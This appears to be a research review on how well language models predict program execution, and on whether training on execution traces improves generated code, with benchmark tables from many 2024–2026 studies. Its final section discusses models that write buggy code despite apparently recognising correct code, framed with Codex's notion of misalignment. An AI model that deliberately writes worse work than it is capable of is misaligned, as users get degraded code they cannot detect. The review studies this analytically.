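Contest programs and their solutions are public, so a model may have seen many programs like the ones in the test. One way around this is to change the language. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with PLSemanticsBench, a test built on a small language that resembles C. The prompt contains a program and the language's complete formal rules, and the model must give the final value of every variable.

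Take three lines in simplified notation:

```c
a = 10;
b = a + 3;
c = b + 2;
```

Under the usual rules, `b` is 13 and `c` is 15. If the rules define "+" as subtraction, `b` is 7 and `c` is 5. A model that subtracts on the second line but adds on the third will answer 9 for `c`. One such error makes the final state wrong, and the human-written programs in the test take a median of 20 steps.

Programmers can redefine operators in real languages such as Python. Thimmaiah and colleagues give the example of a class whose "+" subtracts, so that 10 + 3 gives 7.

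In the "swapped" version of the rules, plus trades places with minus, multiplication with division, less-than with greater-than, equal with not-equal, and "and" with "or". In the "new symbols" version, characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replace the familiar operators and keywords. These are the scores on 162 human-written programs, with rules written in a formal notation called K:

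| Model | No rules given | Standard rules | Swapped rules | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024), told to reason in steps | 75 | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B (2025) | 84 | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| QwQ 32B (2025) | 93 | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 94 | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 100 | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 93 | 100 | 97 | 94 |

Most of the drops in score under swapped rules are very large. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that models often rely on associations from training instead of the rules they are given, which is hard to dispute for most of these models. Most of the models could read the notation, since they matched rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly in a separate multiple-choice test.

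Even so, the first column is evidence that the models have learned the standard semantics, at least for programs of about 20 lines, since GPT-5-mini got every final state right without seeing any rules. A model must have learned that "+" adds before that habit can interfere with an instruction to treat it as subtraction. Human programmers would also make mistakes under the swapped rules, but probably fewer than 97 times in 100.

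Llama scored 56% with the new symbols instead of 3%, so it could use the supplied rules when no familiar meanings competed with them. It may have done this by translating each symbol back into the familiar operator and then running the result as an ordinary program, which still relies on the standard semantics.

The results also depend heavily on how the rules are written. The researchers repeated the test with small-step rules, a finer notation that spells out every operation. QwQ 32B still scored 98% with standard meanings, but with swapped meanings it scored only 7%, compared with 71% under the K rules. Because changing the notation can move the score by 64 points, the test can't be a clean measure of what a model knows about programs.

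Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on these programs hardly fit the paper's title. But it lost accuracy on a harder set of randomly generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, scoring 69% under standard K rules, 26% under swapped rules and 49% with new symbols. In another task, models had to write out the whole execution of the human-written programs, naming the rule applied at each step. Only four of the 11 models got any execution entirely right. Gemini scored 25% with both standard and swapped rules, so its difficulty there came from the amount of exact detail and had little to do with the changed meanings. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how current models would do.

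### Does the program run at all?

Writing out a final state is hard for a model, so Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, set an easier task in the same language. The model must predict whether a program runs or stops with an error and, if it stops, name the rule it violates. They started with 491 valid programs and made five broken copies of each. The errors were a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, and the use of an undeclared variable. Random guessing scores about 17%.

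DeepSeek-Qwen 32B did much better here than on final states. On human-written programs with K rules, it scored 99% with standard rules, 77% with swapped rules and 98% with new symbols. Across all the models, though, new symbols were harder than swapped rules, the reverse of the order in PLSemanticsBench. The median drop from standard rules was 32 points for new symbols and 19 points for swapped rules.

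The choice of errors may explain most of this. Swapping the operators changes how only one of the five errors looks, division by zero. Under the swapped rules, `3045 * 0` is a division by zero, while `3045 / 0` is a harmless multiplication. A model that missed every division by zero and got everything else right would score 83%, not far above the 77% to 81% of the three strongest models under K rules. Marinov and colleagues report that accuracy on division by zero fell under swapped rules. The new symbols, by contrast, also replace the words `break` and `continue`, and accuracy on those two errors fell more than on the others. Both studies therefore fit the explanation that a model fails where a familiar cue is misleading or missing.

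A prediction counts as an error if it cites the wrong rule, even when it correctly identifies the fault. For example, one five-line program sets `ans` to 0 and then computes `156 % ans`. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B correctly reported a remainder by zero but cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. Wrong citations are a small share of the errors, however. On human-written programs, each of the three strongest models made 63 to 169 wrong citations in 5,832 predictions, and declared a broken program runnable 509 to 779 times.

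### Same behavior, different language

A model that judged programs mainly by how they look should do worse at comparing two programs that look nothing alike. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with human-written contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. The model had to say whether two programs for the same problem give the same output for every input. Two solutions counted as equivalent if both passed all the contest's tests, and as different if only one did.

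The most accurate model in the main comparison was OpenAI's o4-mini (2025). Averaging its scores over the languages gives:

| Pairs | Equivalent programs judged correctly | Different programs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| same language | 82% | 88% |
| two languages | 83% | 91% |

When judging whether two programs were equivalent, o4-mini did no worse across languages than within one. This is good evidence that it compares something more abstract than the text, though it may partly be recognizing that both programs use the same well-known algorithm. It was slightly more likely to call two programs equivalent if they were similar in text and structure, but whether they really were equivalent had a far larger effect.

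Some small models failed at the task. Mistral 7B (2024), for example, labeled nearly every pair equivalent, so it scored 100% on the equivalent pairs and 1% to 3% on the rest.

Problem difficulty mattered more than language. On the easiest problems, o4-mini answered "equivalent" for 83.0% of equivalent pairs and 5.5% of non-equivalent pairs. On the hardest, it did so for 54.2% and 33.3%, so it was much worse at telling them apart.

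To find out why it failed, Sun and colleagues ran 900 comparisons three times each. In 162 of them, o4-mini's answer changed from run to run. It was wrong in at least two of the three runs in 81 comparisons, and asking it to reason step by step fixed nine of these. The researchers read its explanations for the other 72:

| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| misunderstood a language feature or built-in function | 11 |
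| lacked mathematical or algorithmic knowledge | 5 |
| misunderstood what counts as equivalent | 1 |
| saw a resemblance and stopped before comparing behavior | 11 |
| compared behavior but misjudged a key property | 6 |
| missed a concrete detail, such as how a variable changes | 21 |
| nothing: the model's answer was correct or defensible | 17 |

Only the first row, with 11 of the 55 genuine errors (20%), covers errors that come from not knowing what the language does. In one case, a program searched a list with `binarySearch`, which can return any of several equal elements, but o4-mini assumed it would return a particular one. The largest group, the missed details, resembles GPT-4's mistake with the growing list. In one example, two programs looked for the factors of a number, and o4-mini overlooked that only the second divided out the factors it had found.

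This breakdown is uncertain because a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and the researchers did not measure how often two people sorting the cases independently would agree. In 13 of the 17 disputed cases, the contest problem accepted more than one answer, so two passing programs could give different answers. Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) and Gemini 3 Flash (2025) both also got 24 of the 81 comparisons wrong, so the errors weren't all peculiar to o4-mini.

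### How much of this comes from text alone

Most of the models discussed so far had gone through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both. Their successes show that full-size models can work out what programs do, but don't show that they learned to do so by predicting ordinary code.

Results from base models come closer to isolating the effect of training on text. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on a family of models called Metis, gives CRUXEval output prediction scores of 40.4% for the base version of Qwen3 8B (2025) and 41.7% for that of Qwen3.5 9B (2026). The 8-billion-parameter model that Meta used to test trace training scored 44.6% when trained without the traces. A correct answer has to match an exact value, often a string or a list, so guessing should score far below 40%. These results are strong evidence that models learn something about execution from text prediction,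 though the scores are well below 94%.

A model labeled *base* may still have been trained on more than ordinary code. The Qwen developers have not published their full training data, which could include step-by-step execution traces or synthetic exercises with their outputs.

More code in the training mix seems to help, or at least not to hurt. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Coder (2024), a family specialized in code, with the general Qwen2.5 base models on 200 CRUXEval problems. At every size from 1.5 billion parameters up, the code model did at least as well as the general one.

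In the smallest pair, with 0.5 billion parameters each, the code model scored 1.0% and the general model scored 7.0%. The code model may have known very little about execution, but its low score can't show that, because in 98.8% of its answers it copied the `??` that marks the blank in the question instead of trying to fill it.

Base models usually take these tests without writing out intermediate steps, which may make them look weaker than they are. In the PLSemanticsBench runs without supplied rules, Qwen2.5-Instruct 32B (2024), which has been fine-tuned but isn't a dedicated reasoning model, predicted the final state of 50% of the human-written programs when it answered directly and 81% when told to reason first. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model of the same size from the same developer, reached 93%. Changing the prompt, with no further training, therefore closed most of the 43-point gap between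 the two models. This fits the view that later training mainly brings out existing abilities, but the model that scored 81% had already been fine-tuned, so some of its ability may not have come from pre-training.

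## Does training on program execution make generated code more correct?

Models trained mostly on ordinary code can trace short programs, but they make many mistakes. If those mistakes are the reason they write incorrect programs, training on execution should improve both output prediction and code generation. The cleanest test would train two copies of a model on the same data, add execution data for only one, and measure prediction and generation separately. Several experiments come close to this design, and they often find that prediction improves far more than generation.

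### Traces in Meta's code world model

The largest of these experiments is Meta's. In its trace format, a run of the summing function with the wrong bound and n = 3 looks roughly like this, with simplified punctuation:

```text
n=3                     total = 0
n=.., total=0           for i in range(1, n):
n=.., total=.., i=1     total += i
n=.., total=1,  i=..    for i in range(1, n):
n=.., total=.., i=2     total += i
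n=.., total=3,  i=..    for i in range(1, n):
n=.., total=.., i=..    return total
returns 3
```

The variables are on the left, and dots mark unchanged values. The model receives the program and a starting point and must predict everything else, including which line runs next.

The training data for *CWM* includes traces of 120 million functions, 33,000 contest programs, and unit tests from more than 21,000 code repositories. The team also used another model, Qwen3 32B, to rewrite traces as step-by-step descriptions in English, and kept about 75 million that had the correct final output. The team hoped a model would find these descriptions easier to use than the original traces when reasoning about code it is writing.

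The evidence on what traces contribute comes from four smaller models with 8 billion parameters. They shared 6 trillion tokens of pre-training and then trained on another trillion tokens, in mixtures that differed as follows:

| Added to the mixture | Output prediction | Input prediction | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 45.4 | 44.1 | 14.6 |
| pull requests | 44.6 | 45.8 | 18.6 |
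| pull requests and traces | 73.9 | 51.5 | 18.4 |
| pull requests, traces and agent sessions | 74.5 | 54.8 | 22.1 |

A pull request is a change that a programmer proposes to a project. Input prediction means finding an input that produces a given output. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* concludes from the two middle rows that researchers should measure execution prediction separately from performance on software tasks, which seems right.

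The two middle models differ only in the traces. Both had the same number of tokens, one trillion, so the traces replaced other material, and the comparison shows what they add beyond more of the usual text. They made no measurable difference on SWE-bench. The scores differed by 0.2 points, which is one problem in 500, and chance alone can easily move such a score by a point or two, so a small benefit or harm could have gone unnoticed. The average loss on the correct fixes, a more sensitive measure, also hardly changed, going from 0.55 to 0.54.

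Training on pull requests had the opposite effect. It raised the SWE-bench score by 4 points and lowered the loss on correct fixes from 0.64 to 0.55, but output prediction got slightly worse. So a model can get better at fixing software without getting better at predicting what functions return.

The last row is harder to interpret. An agent session records a language model's commands and edits as it works in a repository, along with the environment's responses, such as test results and error messages. Meta collected 3 million sessions and trained its models to predict both the actions and the responses, though a random half of the responses did not count toward the loss. These responses are execution data in a broader sense, and the SWE-bench score rose by 3.7 points. But the sessions also show larger models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 235B, looking for bugs and trying to fix them, which is what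 SWE-bench tests. Training on the same sessions with all responses excluded from the loss would show how much of the gain comes from learning what the environment does.

This experiment supports only limited conclusions about traces because it doesn't measure whether the models write better short functions, and it stops before reinforcement learning. Meta's team expected trace training to help partly by providing a better starting point for that later stage.

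The finished 32-billion-parameter model can be compared only roughly with models from other developers, because they differ in far more than their use of traces. Without a reasoning phase, it scored 83.4% on output prediction, against 72.5% for Qwen3 32B. On writing programs, it was ahead on HumanEval+ (75.0% to 72.1%) and behind on MBPP (73.4% to 78.2%). When both models could reason first, they tied at about 94% on judging whether 230 small programs terminate. The same pattern appears here, with a clear lead in predicting outputs and no consistent lead elsewhere.

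### Where the simulated executions fail

A model that can simulate running code could, in principle, check its own drafts. How useful those checks are depends on where the simulation fails. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) studied this in Meta's model. The model traced 85.0% of the CRUXEval functions to the right output and scored 91.4% on 723 runs of functions from HumanEval.

Nearly half of the HumanEval failures happened because the trace exceeded the 8,000-token limit. On CRUXEval, the model's traces use about 23 tokens per executed line, and the summing function executes two lines on every pass. At that rate, the limit allows about 170 passes, so the model could not finish tracing `sum_to(1000)` even if it made no mistakes.

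Most of the other failures on CRUXEval involved text. Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. To find out whether strings themselves were the problem, Rahmani nested simple functions inside one another. With numbers, lists and other types that weren't strings, the model was right on all 70 programs, each with five nested functions. With string functions it did much worse:

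| Nested string functions | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 75% | 58% | 39% | 25% |

The model got 95.3% of single calls to these string functions right. If each step had succeeded independently at that rate, the model would have gotten all five steps right 79% of the time instead of 25%. The strings that earlier steps produce must make later steps harder.

Rahmani blames the way the model splits text into tokens. The separator `-.` is a single token when it stands alone, but in the string `a-.-.b` its characters fall into different tokens, so a model that has to split the string at `-.` can't find that token in it. The explanation is plausible, though retraining the model to read one character at a time would test it more directly. If it is right, some errors in simulated execution have little to do with what the model knows about the programming language.

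Long runs fail for another reason. In one test, a program repeatedly rearranges the values of five variables, and the model must give the final arrangement. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 rearrangements. The mistakes usually began when the model copied the next line of the program incorrectly, which made every later state wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, accuracy was still 90% after 128 rearrangements, so the model could apply an assignment reliably but did not reliably keep track of its position in the program.

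An earlier experiment offers a partial remedy for long traces. In *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on more than 1.5 million executions of about 300,000 Python functions. In one version, the model receives only the program and its current state, predicts the next state, and then discards the old one. This let it follow some runs of up to 14,000 steps. Without the full history, the state has to include facts such as how many times a loop has run. On the short functions in CRUXEval, this version scored 73.3%, while one that kept the whole history scored 78.7%.

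### A reward for predicting what failed programs do

Jiang and colleagues add execution at a later stage, during reinforcement learning. In their method, CodeRL+, the model writes programs and earns a reward for passing tests, as usual. The training procedure then takes programs that failed, gives the model an input, and asks for the final value of each variable. The reward is the share of values that are right:

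$$R_{\text{sem}} = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v_k \in V} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{v}_k = v_k\big]$$

Here V is the set of variables, v̂ₖ is the predicted final value of variable k, and vₖ is the true one. On the summing function with the wrong bound and n = 3, a model that gets `i` right but predicts 6 instead of 3 for `total` scores 0.5.

The added reward gives the model something to learn from even when every program for a problem fails, because several attempts to predict the variables of one failed program will often earn different rewards. Failed programs are also a sensible choice, since the model may have written them because it misjudged what the code would do. But like a trace, the added reward doesn't show that a total of 3 is wrong.

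The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct and 27,000 programming problems. The control was ordinary GRPO with the same settings and only the test reward. In CodeRL+, prediction tasks made up about 40% of each batch once failed programs had accumulated, so the model practiced writing programs less than the control did. Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other models:

| Model and reward | Output prediction | HumanEval | LeetCode | LiveCodeBench | Average for writing |
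|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct, before training | 60.8 | 88.4 | 50.6 | 34.3 | 57.8 |
| tests only | 66.0 | 87.2 | 60.0 | 35.4 | 60.9 |
| tests and variable values | 85.0 | 90.9 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before training | 40.7 | 68.9 | 12.8 | 10.9 | 30.9 |
| tests only | 26.9 | 59.8 | 21.1 | 11.9 | 30.9 |
| tests and variable values | 40.9 | 70.7 | 34.4 | 21.1 | 42.1 |
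| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, before training | 31.1 | 70.1 | 17.8 | 12.5 | 33.5 |
| tests only | 28.0 | 65.2 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 33.5 |
| tests and variable values | 34.9 | 75.0 | 37.8 | 17.4 | 43.4 |

This is the best evidence here that execution data can improve generated programs. For all three models, the average was higher with the added reward than with tests alone. Some individual differences are small. On HumanEval, the 7B model scored 3.7 points higher than the control, a difference of six problems out of 164.

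It is less clear that the models write better programs because they predict execution better. The 7B model's predictions improved by 19 points over the control, but its programs improved by only 2.8. Llama's programs improved by 11.2 points, though its predictions were almost exactly as accurate as before training. If better prediction caused the improvement in programs, the 7B model's programs should have improved the most.

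The added task may also help by keeping reinforcement learning from damaging the model. Training on test rewards alone lowered Llama's HumanEval score by 9 points and its output prediction score by 14. The 7B model's average also fell with two other reinforcement-learning algorithms, from 57.8 to 54.3 with PPO and to 56.2 with REINFORCE++. With the prediction reward added, the averages were 61.7 and 63.3. These are more than 7 points higher than with test rewards alone, but part of each gain only offsets the decline caused by training on test rewards.

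A useful control would add a second task that gives rewards equally often but is unrelated to execution, such as counting how often each variable name appears in the program. Jiang and colleagues did try a version trained only on inputs and outputs, without the variable values, and it did worse on all three kinds of tasks they measured. This suggests the variable values matter, although the two versions also differ in how often a prediction earns partial credit.

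Linear probes also estimated the values of variables from the 7B model's internal states while it wrote HumanEval solutions. In every layer, the probes made smaller errors with CodeRL+ than with the starting model or the control. So the model trained with CodeRL+ does seem to represent more about execution while it writes code, and not only when asked for a prediction. The probes don't show whether it uses that information to choose its code.

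### Better predictions without better programs

The same study compares CodeRL+ with models that other groups trained from the same starting point. Several of them changed one ability without changing the other, or moved the two in opposite directions:

| Model | Main training | Output prediction | Average for writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| starting model | | 60.8 | 57.8 |
| CodeReasoner | predicting inputs and outputs, by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 57.7 |
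| CodeBoost | code-reasoning tasks, by reinforcement learning | 67.2 | 58.4 |
| CODEI/O | predicting inputs and outputs, by fine-tuning | 57.2 | 51.6 |
| OlympicCoder | contest solutions from DeepSeek-R1, by fine-tuning | 68.5 | 50.6 |
| OpenCodeReasoning | up to 730,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1, by fine-tuning | 44.1 | 57.7 |

CodeReasoner, the most informative case, gained 17.7 points on output prediction, but its scores for writing programs hardly changed. Its HumanEval score did not change, its LeetCode score fell 0.6 points, and its LiveCodeBench score rose 0.5 points.

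CodeReasoner also improved on a task that sounds much closer to writing correct programs. The model reads a problem description and an input and must give the correct output, without seeing any program. It scored 65.1%, up from 48.8% for the starting model. Training therefore made it better at stating what a given program does and what a correct program should return, but it did not write correct programs more often. Writing one seems to require something else, such as finding a method that works for every input. Alternatively, training on short answers may have taught the model habits that hurt its longer answers and canceled out a real benefit.

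OpenCodeReasoning's output prediction score, by contrast, fell by almost 17 points, while its average score for writing code stayed the same. These comparisons are less controlled than the one between CodeRL+ and GRPO, because each group used its own data and training budget. But they make it hard to treat output prediction as a measure of how well a model will write code.

### SemCoder and a negative study

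Supervised fine-tuning has produced more conflicting results. Ding, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) reported good ones in *SemCoder*. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on programming problems and on "monologues", which explain in English what a program is for, what must always be true of its results, and how its variables change on a particular input. Some monologues also work backward from an output to a possible input.

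SemCoder scored 65.1% on output prediction and 73.2% on HumanEval. The starting model had scored 41.2% and 47.6%. But any fine-tuning on programming problems would probably have raised the HumanEval score, so the starting model is a weak control. A better one is Magicoder-DS, which came from the same starting model through fine-tuning on programming problems without monologues:

| Model | Output prediction | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench-Lite |
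|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder-DS | 41.9 | 66.5 | 75.4 | 25.5 |
| SemCoder | 65.1 | 73.2 | 79.9 | 22.4 |

SemCoder's lead is much larger and more consistent in prediction than in writing code. Besides adding the monologues, Ding and colleagues checked that every program in their training data ran, whereas about 27% of the Python solutions in Magicoder's data did not. They also used a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, to write the solutions. Cleaner examples of finished programs could alone explain the better results on HumanEval and MBPP.

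In *Do Code Semantics Help?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) ran a better-matched comparison and reached the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned three base models on pairs of a wrong program and its correction, and then on other programming tasks. One run used the pairs without traces, and five others added traces in five formats, including SemCoder's monologues. They conclude that traces cannot significantly improve code generation, and report that training without them gave the best result in seven of nine cases.

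The paper's own results don't support that count as a judgment on traces. In five of the seven cases, the winner was the base model with no fine-tuning at all. In the other two, it was a model that had never trained on the pairs of wrong and corrected programs. Only the run with the same pairs and no traces isolates what the traces did:

| Model | Benchmark | No fine-tuning | Pairs without traces | Pairs with traces, average of five formats | Best format |
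|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | MBPP | 71.9 | 75.9 | 76.1 | 77.2 |
| | BigCodeBench | 41.5 | 45.4 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| | LiveCodeBench (easy) | 40.8 | 35.7 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MBPP | 58.6 | 59.1 | 60.3 | 61.9 |
| | BigCodeBench | 31.4 | 31.6 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| | LiveCodeBench (easy) | 27.3 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | MBPP | 63.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.9 |
| | BigCodeBench | 29.8 | 25.1 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
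| | LiveCodeBench (easy) | 32.8 | 6.7 | 9.4 | 13.0 |

The best of the five trace formats beats the matched control run in all nine rows, but this is weaker evidence against the paper's conclusion than it looks, because five formats get five chances to beat one control. If traces made no difference and the six runs differed only by luck, the best of the five would still beat the control about five times in six, and would do so in all nine rows about 19% of the time.

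Across all formats, which is a fairer count, traces did better in 31 of the 45 comparisons, worse in 13 and the same in one. They did better in 14 of 15 comparisons for Gemma, 12 for Llama and five for DeepSeek-Coder, the only one of the three models built for code. Each model's 15 comparisons share one control run, so an unlucky control run would make every format look good. The averages suggest a benefit of 2 to 3 points for Llama and Gemma and a loss of about 1.5 points for DeepSeek-Coder. It is fair to conclude that traces have no reliable benefit, but these results don't support the stronger claim that they have none.

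Fine-tuning lowered scores far more than any trace raised them. Llama fell from 27.3% to 8.4% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems, and Gemma from 32.8% to 6.7%. Gemma without fine-tuning beat all of its trace-trained versions on all three benchmarks. As with Llama in the CodeRL+ experiment, execution data may appear to help partly because it limits the damage from the rest of the training.

A more basic problem with using this experiment to decide whether better prediction leads to better programs is that the traces hardly improved prediction. Averaged over the five formats, they changed output prediction on CRUXEval by −0.8 points for DeepSeek-Coder, +1.8 for Llama and −0.6 for Gemma. Other parts of the fine-tuning had already raised it a lot, taking DeepSeek-Coder from 40.4% to 55.4% even without the pairs of wrong and corrected programs. Meta's traces, by contrast, raised prediction by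 29 points. The fine-tuning study therefore tests whether traces are worth adding to repair examples, but provides little evidence about what a large gain in prediction would do.

### Why better prediction may not carry over

One reason could be the format of the traces. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same programs with four descriptions of their execution. Output prediction accuracy was 50.6% with full lists of variable values, 50.9% with a format that skips the middle of loops, 55.6% with a shorter list of values, and 63.5% with monologues. The monologues worked best even though they sometimes contained faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right output, while the lists were exact records of real runs. The comparison covers only output prediction, but if format matters as much for writing programs, traces of raw values may be a poor way to teach a model something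 it can use for that task.

Skill at tracing programs may also depend on writing out the steps. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to give outputs directly and another to write a compact trace first. The first scored 49.3% on CRUXEval and the second 79.7%. A model that is halfway through writing a function has no finished program to trace. Unless it stops to trace a completed draft, it may never use most of this skill.

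In one example from *CWM*, a model does something like this while solving a contest problem. It drafts a program, makes up test inputs, predicts the outputs and compares them with what the program returns. The team had not specifically trained it to do this. In another example, the model predicts the trace of a function that doesn't exist yet, then assembles the function from the lines in the trace. These examples show that the behavior is possible, but they don't show how often it leads to a correct program.

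A rough calculation suggests that checking drafts could help a lot. Suppose half of a model's drafts are correct, and the model predicts a draft's output correctly 88% of the time, about as often as Meta's model does with a full trace. Suppose also that it keeps a draft only if the predicted output matches an example from the problem description. Out of 100 drafts, it would keep 44 of the 50 correct ones and at most six of the wrong ones, so at least 88% of those it kept would be correct.

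This assumes that the example exposes every wrong draft, and that the model's mistakes in predicting output are unrelated to its mistakes in writing code. The second assumption is doubtful. A model that treats `range` as including its endpoint will write `range(1, n)`, predict that the function returns 6 for n = 3, and accept the draft. Simulation catches slips that the model would correct on a second look, but it misses errors caused by gaps in the model's knowledge.

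The training method may also matter. Jiang and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning mostly did better than fine-tuning among the models they compared. But reinforcement learning can't be the whole explanation, because CodeReasoner also used it and wrote no better programs. CodeRL+ differs by training the model to predict execution and write programs at the same time, with a reward for the programs based on tests. Perhaps a model learns to connect what code does with what someone asked for only when training also rewards it for writing correct programs. Running CodeRL+ in two stages, with all the prediction first and all the writing afterward, would test this.

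Meta's results show that later training can also improve output prediction without more traces. Before reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 83.3% on output prediction when it reasoned in English and 87.3% when it wrote a full trace. Reinforcement learning on coding, software and mathematics problems raised the score with English reasoning to 94.3%, while the score with full traces barely changed, at 87.7%. After this training, the model predicted outputs best by using the kind of reasoning it had practiced while solving problems, rather than the trace format it had trained on.

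How model size affects the benefit of training on traces remains an open question. The controlled experiments used models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models might make better use of traces, or they might gain less because they already follow programs better without them. In the CodeRL+ study, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved more at writing code than the 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, but it had more room to improve and started without the instruction training that the larger model had received.

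Many wrong programs may have causes other than mispredicted execution. To fix a reported bug in a large project, a model has to find the right file and understand what the users expected, and neither requires predicting the values of variables. A model asked to sum "the numbers up to n" might also take the phrase to exclude n. It could then write `range(1, n)`, correctly predict that the function returns 3 for n = 3, and fail to detect the error.

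Wang and colleagues gave models real execution traces, so the models didn't have to predict what their programs did. Seven models wrote solutions to easy LiveCodeBench problems, ran them on the public tests and revised the ones that failed. In some runs they saw only the ordinary test output, and in others they also saw a trace in one of four formats. The traces raised the final score in 11 of the 28 comparisons, lowered it in nine and made no difference in eight. The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, because several models were already at or near 100% and the gaps between scores are consistent with a set of only 26 problems. Still, if the main obstacle for these models had been not knowing what their programs did, the traces should have helped more often.

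## Do wrong programs come from missing knowledge or from what training rewarded?

If real traces seldom help a model fix its programs, many of its mistakes may not come from ignorance of what code does. A model might distinguish correct code from incorrect code and still write the incorrect version, because pre-training rewarded it for producing likely continuations of text, and a likely continuation can contain a bug.

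Chen and colleagues drew this distinction when they assessed the risks of Codex. They call a system incompetent if it lacks the ability to do a task that people want it to do, and misaligned if it is "capable" of the task but "chooses" not to do it. They put both words in quotation marks, and "chooses" need not imply intention. In practice, the evidence for misalignment is that a model succeeds at a task in one setting but fails in another where the task is no harder.

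### Bugs in the prompt

Codex wrote worse code after prompts that contained subtle bugs than after clean ones, even when the prompt also told it to write correct code. This gap grew with the size of the model. However, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger language models do worse, points out that larger models still wrote more correct code after buggy prompts than smaller ones did.

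Text prediction rewards this behavior because bugs cluster. Suppose that careful programmers wrote 80% of files and put a bug in 5% of their functions, while careless ones wrote the other 20% and put a bug in 40% of theirs. The first function in a file then has a bug 12% of the time. If it does, the file probably comes from a careless programmer, and the chance of a bug in the next function is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05^2 + 0.2 \times 0.4^2}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.034}{0.12} \approx 28\%$$

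If, hypothetically, 38% of functions that follow two buggy ones are also buggy, and the share is lower after correct ones, a model that predicts text well should imitate that pattern. To do so, it has to detect the bugs. Larger models may detect subtler bugs, which would explain why the gap grows with model size. On this account, writing worse code after buggy code is a sign that the model can recognize bugs.

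The bugs could also mislead a model about the task. If every earlier function in a file leaves out the last number, a model could reasonably infer that ranges in this project exclude it.

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports a far larger drop when the bug was in the unfinished code that the model had to complete, as if the prompt for the summing function ended with `for i in range(1, n):`. On a version of HumanEval with such bugs, pass@1 fell from 41.1–54.9% to 0.5–3.1%. The study suggests that the models either ignored the bug and wrote their usual ending, or reacted to it but couldn't work around it. But producing a working function from buggy code is harder than finishing correct code, so the drop doesn't show that the models had an ability they failed to use.

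### Repeating old bugs

More recent experiments test whether models reproduce bugs from published code. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 bugs from open-source Java projects and gave seven models the code up to the line where each bug had occurred. On average, the models wrote about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones, judged by similarity to the fixed line and the original buggy line. In one case, the line should have used the outline of a second shape, `p2`, but both the original programmer and GPT-3.5 wrote `p1`.

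On average, 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, and for GPT-4o (2024) it was 83%. A model could produce an identical bug by remembering it or by making the same natural mistake as the programmer. These lines were also hard to get right, since someone had already made a mistake there. GPT-4 got 12% of them right, compared with 30% of lines in ordinary code.

In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) studied how much memorization contributes to bugs in generated code. They tested small open models on bugs that had been fixed by changing one line, and searched the models' public training corpus for the buggy and fixed versions. In 67% of cases, the corpus contained neither. The models wrote the buggy line far more often than the fix, and the gap was larger when the corpus contained the bug. Having only the fix in the corpus helped very little.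 This fits the idea that training on a bug teaches a model to repeat it.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also scored both versions by the probabilities that the model gave to their tokens. By two of the measures, the lowest and the highest probability of any token in the line, the models consistently preferred the fix. This looks like a model that recognizes the right code but writes the wrong code. However, neither measure is the probability of writing the whole line. Suppose that each version has three tokens:

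| Version | Token probabilities | Probability of the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| fix | 0.30, 0.30, 0.95 | 9% |
| bug | 0.25, 0.90, 0.90 | 20% |

The fix's least likely and most likely tokens both have higher probabilities than the bug's, yet the model will write the bug more than twice as often. This example doesn't require the model to know which line is correct. Another measure, how unevenly the probabilities are spread, favored the bug when the corpus contained only the bug.

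Neither study put a bug in the prompt, so they don't show whether models from 2025 and 2026 still write worse code after buggy code, as Codex did. Test-based rewards may have weakened this tendency, because a program that fails its tests gets no reward for matching the code around it.

### Predicting success before any code exists

Researchers can also look for unused knowledge in a model's internal states. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The model solved 178 of them on the first attempt. Di Cicco recorded its internal state at the end of each prompt, before it had written anything, and trained a linear probe on those states to predict whether the program would pass.

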